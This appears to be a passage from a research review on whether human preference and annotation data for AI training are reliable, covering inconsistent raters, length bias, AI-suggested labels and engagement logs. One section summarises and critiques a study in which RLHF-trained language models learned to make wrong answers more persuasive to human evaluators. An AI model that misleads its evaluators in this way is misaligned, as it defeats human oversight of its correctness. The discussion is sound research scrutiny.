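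The sorting also depended on the coder's judgment. The researchers report that all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and other generic content were non-attitudes, while none of those on subjective or value-laden content were. This result partly reflects the coding criteria, because one criterion for a non-attitude was that nobody could plausibly have a preference about such content. That seems fair for the greeting, but a person who scores each reply relative to others they have just seen might also give the same greeting quite different scores. The researchers acknowledge that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical in the data.

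Assigning one of the four types requires a guess about what went on in the person's mind, whereas the five markers describe the conditions of the choice. Combining the two could show, for example, whether non-attitudes become more common as the subject becomes less familiar, but 44 selected pairs are too few to test this.

### Consistency and harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure to study how inconsistency affects a dataset as a whole. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated the variance of each person's ratings within each theme. They divided this by the variance they would expect from the same number of prompts drawn at random from those the person rated. If someone's ratings of privacy prompts have a variance of 450 and random groups have a variance of 900, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 1 means that knowing the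 theme doesn't help predict how the person will rate a prompt. Most people's ratios were below 1.

People with higher ratios, whom the paper calls less consistent, rated content as less harmful (correlation −0.65). The less consistent half gave ratings 13.19 points lower on average than the other half. If the two groups are equal in size, the overall average lies halfway between them, so dropping the less consistent half would raise it by only about 6.6 points. The paper's abstract instead describes a shift of over 13 points from filtering out inconsistent annotators, which is the difference between the two groups.

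The paper also reports that filtering flips the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. This figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and used a score of 50 to divide the two labels. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 labels, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, or 28 of the 150 prompts. Removing the less consistent half would then flip 17 labels, or 11%.

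Even 11% is probably more than an ordinary dataset would show. Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts, whose labels flip easily, and 64% of the prompts were at the middle three of eleven harm levels. The paper does not compare the result with randomly chosen halves, which would show how many labels flip simply because different people are rating.

A more basic problem is that the ratio may not measure unreliability. Li and colleagues generated prompts on the same subject that ranged from benign to clearly harmful. A person who notices that some questions about self-harm are innocent will give varied ratings within that theme, and lower ratings on average than someone who rates every mention of self-harm as dangerous. Careful discrimination could therefore produce both a high ratio and the negative correlation with harm. The analysis does not rule this out, so dropping raters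 with high ratios may be unfair.

Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they leave open whether filtering or weighting would improve one.

They tested whether a developer could predict which raters would be inconsistent. Age, education, politics, psychological traits and other characteristics explained almost none of the inconsistency. The theme of the prompts accounted for over four times as much variance in the ratio as differences between people did. A developer would therefore learn more by checking which subjects produce scattered ratings than by screening raters. Screening could also change whose views the data represent. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings and more educated people gave lower ones, although these and other personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation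 in ratings.

This null result is only weak evidence about whether inexperience is a marker of unreliable judgments. The data include a survey of how familiar people are with AI, but the analysis uses it only as part of a broad factor that also covers empathy and imagination. Nobody measured how much the people rating reactor prompts knew about the subject.

### Planned repeats

Tests designed in advance avoid many of these problems, because the researcher knows how many items people saw twice. In the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people kept the same preference in 68% of cases after three days. What this implies about a single judgment depends on how errors arise. Suppose each person has a lasting preference between two answers, and each judgment matches it with probability p, independently of the other judgment. The two judgments then agree with probability

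p² + (1 − p)²

which equals 68% when p is 80%. On this simple model, one recorded choice in five would go against the person's own lasting preference. If people remembered their earlier answers, the true error rate is higher. If some who changed their answer only moved to "about the same", it is lower.

Under the same model, the agreement rates for strong and weak preferences correspond to p of about 85% and 71%. With only 46 and 29 comparisons, this difference could easily be due to chance, although it seems natural that strong preferences last longer. Keeping only the strong preferences also discarded more than half of the judgments in which people preferred one answer, leaving 291 of 673.

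Raters who are consistent with themselves can still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators barely changed their similarity ratings when they repeated them. But they agreed little with one another about how similar two responses were in meaning, scoring 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the annotators seem to have applied their own standards consistently, though a developer who saw only the disagreement might have blamed careless rating.

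Some projects now plan for repeated questions from the start. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) asks people which actions a robot should take in 1,800 scenarios, and every participant answers the same 20 randomly chosen scenarios twice. Because everyone repeats the same scenarios, differences in consistency between participants cannot come from some people repeating harder ones. The benchmark's results give more weight to participants who answer more consistently.

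Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a similar number, 15 to 20 repeats per person, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to an annotation budget of $5,000. This is cheap, but 20 repeats give only a rough estimate of one person's consistency. If someone's true consistency is 70%, the measured figure could easily fall between 50% and 90%. Repeats are more useful for finding which types of question produce unstable answers, because a developer can pool them across people.

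### Experience and time among lawyers

Inexperience is hard to study in most datasets because they contain no independent standard for a good judgment. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) created one in *JudgmentBench* by instructing a language model to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three quality levels, labelled excellent, good and intermediate. Then 51 practising lawyers compared pairs of answers without being told the levels, and preferred the higher-level answer 67% of the time.

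Senior lawyers picked the higher level less often than junior ones, the opposite of what we would expect if experience made judgments more reliable. Lawyers with at most three years of practice chose it 75% of the time, compared with 56% for those with at least twenty years. These two groups had only three and seven lawyers, but the rates in between also tended to fall as experience rose.

Length may explain part of this. The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so a lawyer who always picked the longer answer would have scored almost perfectly. To test this, the researchers had the model lengthen the weaker answer in some pairs, so that a 700-word answer paired with a 1,000-word excellent one would grow to about 1,300 words. Twelve lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. They preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

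Yang and colleagues estimate the role of length by assuming that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changed. In that case

70.3 = 50 + quality + length

43.7 = 50 + quality − length

so length contributed 13.3 percentage points and everything else 7.0. About two thirds of the original advantage was therefore associated with length. This is not necessarily a bias, since a longer legal answer may cover more exceptions, and the rewritten answers may have improved in substance as well. But it changes how to read the results by experience. If senior lawyers cared less about length, they would have departed from the intended order without judging any worse.

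Pooling the comparisons in the same dataset does not rule out a shared bias. When the researchers fitted Bradley-Terry scores to all the lawyers' comparisons on each task, the three levels usually came out in the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. That looks much better than the 67% success rate of individual comparisons, but a shared preference for long answers would have produced the same ranking.

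Time taken is another possible sign of an unreliable choice. Lawyers picked the higher level in 65% of comparisons when they worked faster than the median and in 71% when they worked more slowly. The difference is modest, and the slower comparisons may have involved different tasks. Recorded time is also a poor measure of attention. In 56 evaluations it exceeded 30 minutes, in one case reaching over two days, presumably because someone had left the page open.

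Years in practice are also only a proxy for how much feedback someone has had on this kind of choice. A lawyer with twenty years' experience has had plenty of feedback on legal work, but may have had none on comparing AI-written answers.

### Case length in medicine

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) examines 26,804 comparisons of chatbot answers, made by more than 736 clinicians who did not know which model had written which answer. The clinicians also scored answers for accuracy and harmlessness from −2 to +2, with negative scores marking clinically meaningful failures.

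The models gave worse answers to longer cases. Accuracy failures rose from 24% for short cases to 39% for long ones, and harmlessness failures rose from 22% to 37%. If length is a rough measure of complexity, the models struggled with complex cases, but that doesn't mean the clinicians chose less reliably. The researchers report that preferences and safety scores diverged in both short and long cases.

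Splitting the answers by length gives a more direct hint that some of the clinicians' preferences are unreliable. Among short answers, the models clinicians preferred tended to have higher accuracy scores (correlation 0.62), but among long answers there was almost no relationship (0.01). Clinicians may find errors harder to spot in a long answer, or may take length as a sign of thoroughness. But each correlation rests on only about a dozen models, which did not all answer the same cases, so the contrast is weak evidence for either explanation.

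The same clinicians both compared and scored the answers, so their choices can be checked against their own scores. In the 5,168 comparisons with both kinds of data, clinicians rarely chose an answer they had scored as worse (4.0% of comparisons for harmlessness and 2.1% for accuracy). Elhassan and colleagues put more emphasis on the cases in which the chosen answer scored no better than the other, which made up 46% of comparisons for harmlessness and 39% for accuracy. Most of these are ties, though, and a clinician can reasonably choose the clearer of two equally safe answers. The low rate of contradictions is fairly reassuring about the individual choices, unless clinicians adjusted their scores to match their choices.

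### What the datasets record

Most preference datasets would not support even these imperfect checks. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used datasets lack repeated items, reworded versions and information about time. A standard record contains only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, so a developer can estimate complexity from the texts but can check little else. The table compares this standard format with the datasets discussed here.

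| Dataset | Evidence on complexity | Evidence on inexperience | Check on a person's consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard comparison record | Length and wording of the texts | None | None |
| *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* | Wording of prompts and answers | Stated familiarity with language models | Accidental repeats, linked by a pseudonymous ID |
| PluriHarms, from Li and colleagues | Wording of prompts | Survey of AI literacy | Seven pairs of similar prompts |
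| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Length and wording of the texts | None used | 75 repeats after three days |
| JudgmentBench, from Yang and colleagues | Task type, answer length, time taken | Years in practice, job title, practice area | 300 pairs judged again with one answer rewritten |
| Clinical comparisons, from Elhassan and colleagues | Length of case and answer | None used | Safety scores from the same clinician |
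| *RobotEQ 3.0* | Number of candidate actions | None used | 20 repeated scenarios per person |

The table has no columns for the other three markers because none of these fields reveals them. Passivity depends partly on how the options are displayed. An annotator who takes whichever answer comes first resembles an employee who keeps the default, and an annotator might similarly leave a rating slider at its starting value of 50. Yang et al. and Elhassan et al. both randomised parts of the presentation, but a developer can measure the effect of order only if each record stores the order the annotator saw.

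Some datasets record which model wrote each response. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for instance, used randomly chosen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Such records would help a developer notice if one company's responses won unusually often, but that could simply mean its model was better. The model's name also doesn't show whether anyone with a stake in the result recruited, paid or instructed the annotators.

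Present bias may take a different form in annotation than in saving or watching television. Annotators usually gain nothing immediate from choosing one answer over another, so recording the same choice at different delays would probably reveal little. Finishing early is the more tempting reward, so present bias would show up as rushed judgments.

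## Experiments that change the conditions of judgment

Clinicians' preferences tracked accuracy less closely for long answers than for short ones. Their data cannot show that length was the reason, because long answers also differ from short ones in subject and difficulty. To find a cause, researchers have to change one condition for some people and not for others. They have run such experiments fairly thoroughly on labels suggested by an AI model, but much less on answer length, experience and display order.

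### Answer length and missed errors

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals whether each of 15 ChatGPT answers was correct. The questions came from a standard test of critical thinking. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the conclusion but not the reasoning, so a careful reader could notice the mismatch. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers grouped them into short, medium and long.

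People caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. They recognised correct answers between 71% and 81% of the time, whatever the length.

This is weak evidence about the effect of length. Everyone judged the same 15 answers, and no answer appeared in two lengths. Only seven answers were wrong, two or three in each length group, so the medium group may just have contained the more obvious errors. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% intervals of 13% to 42% for short answers and 36% to 71% for medium ones. Longer answers also took longer to read, so a real effect could come from the amount of text, the time spent or fatigue, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge. A cleaner test would put the same error into a 50-word and a 150-word answer, show them to different people, and fix the reading time.

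The type of error may matter more than the length of the text. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures on greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. They caught 82% of the errors when a digit was wrong and about 77% when the figure came from the wrong cell, but only 31% when they had to apply a rule about which emissions count. Each type of error appeared in just a few tables, so the particular tables may explain some of this large gap.

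It also affects pooling. Suppose five people check each figure independently and the majority decides. Voting then makes easy errors more likely to be caught and hard ones less likely. If each person catches an error 82% of the time, the majority catches it 96% of the time. If each catches it 31% of the time, the majority catches it only 18% of the time.

### Help with checking

If complexity causes people to miss errors, helping them check should improve their judgments. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) tested tools that search the web or run code, but only with AI models as judges. People took part in just one comparison, without tools. They chose between two long factual answers, one of which contained planted errors, and picked the better one 77% of the time when they did not call a tie. So people miss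 planted errors fairly often, but the study does not show whether tools would help them.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) split crowdworkers into ten groups of about 72 and asked them whether single sentences from a chatbot's answers were accurate. One group worked without the AI. Eight groups saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output, such as its search results, the quotes it had selected, its reasoning or its verdict. The last group saw the AI's arguments for both verdicts. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least confident. Its own verdict was right for 60.5% of them.

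| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. Search results with quotes were the only kind of help that reliably raised overall accuracy. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that people's mistakes had become much more like the AI's.

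Explanations do not always have this effect. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who saw explanations that quoted the relevant evidence did not rely more on wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. But the people who saw no explanation still received advice, so this result is compatible with Google DeepMind's.

### When the answers change and the judges do not

An earlier experiment kept the conditions of judgment fixed and changed the answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers saw a question about a long text, two answers, and a model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Both groups judged output from a model before and after training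 on human feedback, without knowing which version had produced it.

The training barely improved the models' correctness but made their mistakes more convincing. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, readers accepted the wrong answer 41% of the time before and 65% after. With a different reward model the figures were 47% and 70%, and for programs they were 30% and 48%. The evaluators had not become less diligent, since readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

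Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the training. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each text, which in about 86% to 88% of cases was too little to determine the answer. The reward model saw none of the text, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When the researchers gave both models the full text, used a newer language model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did this for one of the two reading setups and did not repeat the tests with people.

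*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* is a version of the critique that includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that many companies cut off long texts to save computing power, and that hiding the text from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check it. The first point seems fair for some developers. But without the relevant text, a reward model can learn little except how persuasive an answer is, so the experiment probably overstates how much ordinary training misleads people.

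The critique does not undermine the human measurements. The same people, with the same time limit, accepted far more wrong answers from one model than from the other. A developer who measures annotators' reliability on the current model's outputs therefore cannot assume that they will be as reliable on the next model's. The experiment does not show the effect of the time limit, because nobody worked without one.

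### Labels suggested by a model

Developers often speed up annotation by letting a model propose labels for people to review. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how this affects labelling in a study of 410 crowdworkers. Most of them labelled excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid and vaccination, choosing from 20 themes. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as a list, as a list marked as AI-generated, or already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition, and a label counted if at least three of them applied it.

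People applied 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen when they worked alone, and 81% to 87% when they saw its suggestions. The suggestions changed what an analyst would conclude from the data. For example, the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data applied to 4 of the 200 excerpts when people worked alone and to 19 when they saw GPT-4's list. The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better, although its own labels were the same. Its score for agreement with the human labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79, where 1 means perfect agreement.

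Themes are partly a matter of interpretation, so the experiment cannot show that the suggestions made the labels worse. People working alone may have missed themes that the list would have reminded them of. The suggestions also did not save time. People took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, though they spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

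Seeing GPT-4's suggested labels seems to have mattered more than finding them already in place, since all three formats gave similar results by majority vote. Highlighted labels come closest to a default, so if passivity were the main cause, highlighting should have had a much larger effect than a list, which people had to read and then act on. Highlighting did make unanimity more common, with all five people applying 38% of GPT-4's labels when they were highlighted, compared with as few as 28% in the other formats and 8% without suggestions.

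### Agreement, effort or trust

Someone may accept a suggestion because they independently reached the same view, because rejecting it takes more work, or because they think its author knows better. The recorded label is the same in all three cases.

An unassisted group shows how often people would have given the AI's answer anyway. In the Google DeepMind experiment, people working alone made the same mistake as the AI fact-checker on about 38% of the sentences it got wrong, compared with about 55% for people who saw its reasoning and verdict. At least 30% of the shared mistakes in the assisted group (about 17 of the 55 points) would not have happened without the AI. The true share is higher if the AI's output also kept some people from making a mistake they would have made alone. The same calculation for GPT-4's suggested themes gives just over half.

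To determine whether the remaining acceptances came from low effort or from trust, researchers need more groups besides the unassisted one. These groups must all see the same suggestion and differ only in how much work it takes to reject it or in who is named as its author.

Beck and colleagues varied how much work it took to reject a suggested figure. Participants believed the figures came from an AI, though the researchers had written them. A randomly chosen half had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so effort does affect acceptance. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other half, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The paper's abstract presents the extra work as harmful, but on these numbers it mostly made people more inclined to accept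 figures, whether or not they were correct.

Bonuses for accuracy had little effect in two studies. In *Bias in the Loop*, a bonus for the most accurate 10% of annotators made no meaningful difference. Jain and colleagues offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy, but this did not significantly raise overall accuracy, with or without AI help. Either people were already trying, or the bonuses were too small or too hard to win.

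The evidence on trust is mostly correlational. People who felt more positive about AI let more of its errors through, but Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes rather than assigning them, so some other difference between the people may explain the result. They did randomly assign whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, and this had no clear effect on how people treated the next seven. This is some evidence against the idea that people adjust their trust to a track record, although they presumably had to spot the early errors themselves. Schroeder and colleagues found that telling people the labels came from AI made little difference. A stronger test would attribute the same labels to an expert for some people and to a beginner for others.

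These experiments do not show third-party influence in the full sense, because nobody with a stake in the labels wrote the suggestions. They do show how such influence could work. If a company supplied the suggestions and then measured its model against the reviewed labels, the model would score higher, even if the company had not intended this.

### Accepting a false record of one's own choice

An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that asking annotators to confirm or explain their choices would catch few careless ones. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People noticed 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never noticed one.

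Some participants' explanations still fitted the answer they had originally chosen, so an undetected swap does not prove that the person had no preference. The page also hid the other answer, and some people may have noticed the swap without objecting. Many of the pairs were probably close, since participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, and chance would give 50%. Still, if people will defend an answer they rejected a moment earlier, their explanation is poor evidence that the recorded choice is right.

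### Practice, training and hindsight

Researchers cannot randomly turn people into experts, so any comparison of experts and lay annotators may reflect other differences between the groups. Jain and colleagues used specially trained raters to determine which sentences were accurate, and untrained crowdworkers agreed with those raters 75.1% of the time. This measures how far lay judgments depart from trained ones, but it assumes the trained raters were right.

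In a later round, after the same pool of crowdworkers had practised, people working without AI help scored 82.7%. Practice may have improved their judgment, but less able raters may also have dropped out, and there was no comparison group without practice. Comparisons within the later round are more informative. Search results and quotes no longer helped, and the full output with the AI's verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences. Help that suits beginners can therefore become useless or harmful to the same workforce a few months later, and a developer who tests it only once would miss the change.

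Researchers can assign people to training more easily than they can assign expertise. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare routes that a vehicle took across a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the goal. Some people learned to prefer the route that had collected more points so far. Others learned to prefer the route whose moves came closest to the best possible play, even if the points would arrive later. People were randomly assigned to groups of ten, and those who had learned a rule made choices that matched it significantly more closely than untrained people's choices did.

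The training did not carry over well from one grid to another. When people judged routes on a new grid, only those who had learned the simpler points rule still followed it more closely than untrained people. The researchers suspect that the harder rule left the others too tired. Following the rule more closely also did not always help the system trained on people's answers, since one trained on answers from people who had learned the points rule performed comparatively poorly.

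In a separate experiment with about 40 people per group, the researchers also changed people's answers without any training, by displaying each route's score under one of the rules. They did not tell people to use the score, but choices still moved towards that rule. Rewording the question had a similar effect in some settings. Participants were applying a scoring system the researchers had taught them, not expressing their own wishes. But the experiments show that whoever designs an annotation task can push the answers towards the pattern their algorithm assumes, and in a real project that designer has an interest in the result.

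Training makes people better at comparing options, but it cannot show them how a choice will turn out. A person may compare two cameras expertly and still not know whether they will enjoy owning the one they pick. *RLHS* (2025) describes an experiment that helps separate skill at comparing options from knowledge of how a choice turns out. Shoppers in a simulated marketplace got advice from an AI model, decided whether to buy an item, and immediately rated their satisfaction. After considering more information about how the purchase would work out, they rated their satisfaction again and chose whether to keep or return the item.

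Because the same person gives both ratings, a change between them is more likely to reflect missing information at first than a lack of skill. Models trained on immediate ratings did marginally better on the first rating than models trained on hindsight ratings. A developer who collected only immediate ratings, as most annotation projects do, would therefore have had no reason to train on hindsight ratings. However, reading about the outcome of a simulated purchase is a poor substitute for experiencing the outcome of a real one.

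### Display order

Wu recounts the best-known evidence that position affects choice, an experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four pairs of stockings. Although the pairs were identical, people preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason.

Beck and colleagues cite earlier studies in which presentation order and screen layout also affected human annotators' performance. A developer who collects comparisons needs to know specifically how much more often people choose an answer because it comes first, but there are few published estimates of this for people judging AI answers. The many measurements of position effects in AI judges are not a substitute, because people and models may respond to position for different reasons.

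The figure would be easy to calculate wherever the order of the answers is random and recorded. If position has no effect, the first answer should win about half of comparisons. With 2,400 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so a developer would notice a win rate of 53%.

### Which markers have experimental support

The strongest experimental evidence in AI annotation is for passivity, if accepting a suggestion counts as passive. This only partly resembles retirement savings, where an employee who does nothing joins the plan, because most annotators who saw GPT-4's list still had to select the labels themselves. An experiment closer to the savings plans would fill in a randomly chosen rating that stands unless the annotator changes it.

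For complexity, there is better evidence that help with checking improves accuracy than that length reduces it. For inexperience, training clearly changes how people answer, but the benefits of practice and of knowing the outcome have less support. The case that third parties influence choices rests partly on experiments showing that suggestions and interfaces change people's answers, and partly on an assumption, borrowed from marketing, that interested parties will use them to their advantage.

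The case for present bias in annotators rests entirely on analogy with saving and consumption. None of these experiments compared what annotators planned to do with what they did. Researchers could run a simple test by asking annotators before a session how long they intend to spend on each item, then checking whether they keep to it in the last half hour and whether their judgments get worse if they don't.

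## Logged behaviour on platforms

Annotators know that someone wants their opinion. People scrolling through a feed mostly don't think about the record they leave, and they are looking at something enjoyable. Haste and temptation should therefore matter more in logged behaviour than in annotation. Some of the evidence on haste is experimental, but the work on temptation consists mostly of models, plus a few recent studies that compare engagement with what people say they want.

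### What recommenders learn from hurried choices

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether a recommender system picks up more prejudice from hurried choices than from careful ones. Participants chose four films out of 42 and received a link to watch one of them. Each film came with a stranger's real review, to which the researchers had randomly assigned a name that signalled race and gender, such as "Amanda A." If participants favoured films recommended by their own group, the names must have been the reason.

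Some participants, chosen at random, had five minutes, were told this was not much time, and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes, were told this was plenty, and saw a clock that counted in minutes.

Experiment 1 had 981 participants. Those with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if someone from their own group recommended it, and those under time pressure were 3.1 points more likely. This fits the idea that prejudice affects people's choices more when they choose automatically, but judging by the significance levels in the paper, the difference between the two conditions could easily be due to chance.

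The participants in Experiment 2 were 753 white men, which made it simpler to define each participant's own group. They favoured their own group by 0.8 points when they had plenty of time and by 0.5 points under time pressure. Neither figure differs reliably from zero, and the difference between them is in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts.

The researchers then trained one recommender on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same new participants. In experiment 1, the recommender trained on hurried choices placed own-group films 2.7 places higher than the rest, compared with about 1 place for the other recommender. In experiment 2, the figures were 3.3 and 1.9 places, although the choices had shown no significant preference.

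A ranking can magnify a small preference because the recommender averages over factors it can't observe. Suppose an own-group name adds 1 point to a film's appeal. Genre and rating, which the recommender can observe, make appeal vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and unobserved factors add variation with a standard deviation of 5 points. If we draw one film from each group at random, the own-group film has more appeal about 56% of the time. The recommender's predictions leave out the unobserved factors, so it ranks the own-group film higher 76% of the time.

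This doesn't explain why the hurried recommender was more biased in experiment 2 even though the hurried choices were not. People in a hurry may have paid less attention to genre and ratings. If those differences spread films out by only half a point, the 76% in the example rises to 92%, even though the names affect choices as much as before. Haste would then have added only noise to the choices, and the ranking would have turned that noise into bias. The published results don't show whether this happened, but the possibility is a reason not to treat noise in logged behaviour as harmless.

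### Two rankings on Facebook

The same researchers carried out the Facebook audit that Morewedge and colleagues use as their example. Over video calls, 662 American users shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see the posts by people among the first 60 items in their News Feed. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, those by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher. The researchers also looked at the first 60 friend suggestions in People You May Know for 436 users. They detected no difference there, and their estimates rule out an own-group advantage of more than about 0.19 places.

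They repeated the audit with 200 users in India, defining groups by religion. Posts by friends of the user's own religion ranked 1.11 places higher in News Feed. In People You May Know the difference was about a fifth of a place, but with so few users it could have been as large as 0.84 places.

Agan and colleagues attribute the contrast to people thinking more about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. To check this, they surveyed 300 users, who reported more deliberation over friend suggestions than over posts on all nine measures, such as carefulness and mental effort. The differences ranged from 0.05 to 0.53 standard deviations, with a difference of 0.22 on a combined index, so friending is only somewhat more deliberate.

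*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) cites the contrast between the two rankings as part of the evidence that automatic behaviour contributes to the bias in News Feed. The audit researchers are more cautious, and rightly so, because the two products differ in many other ways. For example, News Feed ranks posts by existing friends and may take into account how often the user is in touch with them. If people are closer to friends of their own race, a ranking based on closeness would look like prejudice. The gap remained when the researchers excluded family members, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because people also have close friends outside their family.

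The audits also used different measures. Users said how much they wanted to see each post, but for friend suggestions they said how familiar the person was. Someone may know a former colleague well and have no wish to befriend them, so the second audit compared people who were equally familiar, not equally wanted. Both audits covered only the first 60 entries and would have missed any bias in who got onto the list. A cleaner test would randomly slow down some users' reactions to posts and train the same ranking system separately on the fast and slow reactions.

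For 104 of the users, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts each had reacted to or commented on. Friends of the user's own race wrote 44.7% of the ten posts that users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten in the feed, and 59.9% of the ten they had interacted with. A system that learned from the interactions would infer a stronger preference for the user's own race than users stated. Some of the difference may come from the feed, since people can only react to posts they see. People may also comment on a close friend's news out of obligation. Users could have hidden a real preference when rating posts, but when the researchers asked 50 of them what the study was about, nobody mentioned race.

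### When the plan and the act disagree

Haste can be a problem even if a person's wishes stay the same. With present bias, a person's ranking of options changes as the reward gets closer. The usual model multiplies all future costs and benefits by a factor β, which is below 1 for a present-biased person. A second factor, δ, discounts them for each additional day of delay.

Take someone with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 who is thinking about going for a run. The run costs 4 in effort on the day and brings a benefit of 6 the day after. The evening before, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, so the run is worth

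½ × (−4 + 6) = +1

and the person plans to go. When the moment comes, the effort is immediate and only the benefit is discounted:

−4 + ½ × 6 = −1

so the person stays at home. For temptations the signs are reversed. If a late episode gives 4 in enjoyment tonight and costs 6 in tiredness tomorrow, it is worth −1 in the plan and +1 at the moment of choice.

A viewer with no present bias who counts tiredness as -3 instead of -6 also values the episode at +1, and leaves the same entry in the viewing log. But only this viewer would have planned in the afternoon to watch.

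Watch lists and rental queues are among the few places where ordinary logs record what people plan to do, but people who don't follow a plan haven't always lost control. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) describes how one of its authors ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, as a first DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight. The author apparently did want to see the film, but at home there was usually something more tempting to do.

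### Why longer use is ambiguous

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) work out what a platform can learn from session length about a user with two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. They assume that the platform's operators want to make users happy, so the problems they find don't depend on greed.

A session is a series of items, such as videos or posts. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Each item also takes time that would have been worth W to the user elsewhere. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to it, which happens with probability p, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave.

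It takes 1/(1 − q) items on average for the reflective self to have had enough, and each of these is worth v − W. The user would now like to leave but can only do so once an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts together gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

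The reflective self can foresee all this and visits the platform only if the value is positive. With W set to 1, the table shows three ways a platform could lengthen sessions from five items to eight.

| Content | v | q | p | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 2 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to stop | 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
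| Slower to give users what they came for | 1.25 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

A log of session lengths looks the same in all three cases, although users are better off in one and worse off in two. The last row describes something like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough, and it involves no loss of control.

If the platform keeps making its content harder to stop consuming, average sessions reach ten items when p is 5/6, and by then the user gets no value from visiting. Any further increase in p makes the user quit. The platform's records would show engagement rising steadily until the user suddenly left, with no warning in the session lengths.

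Items with more impulsive appeal can also be more valuable. Suppose each item is worth 2 + p. The user is then best off when p is about 0.55, with sessions of 6.2 items, of which 1.2 are unwanted. Sessions are longest, at 14.5 items, when p is about 0.9, but the user gains nothing from them. A platform that tried to eliminate all unwanted use would therefore also miss the best outcome.

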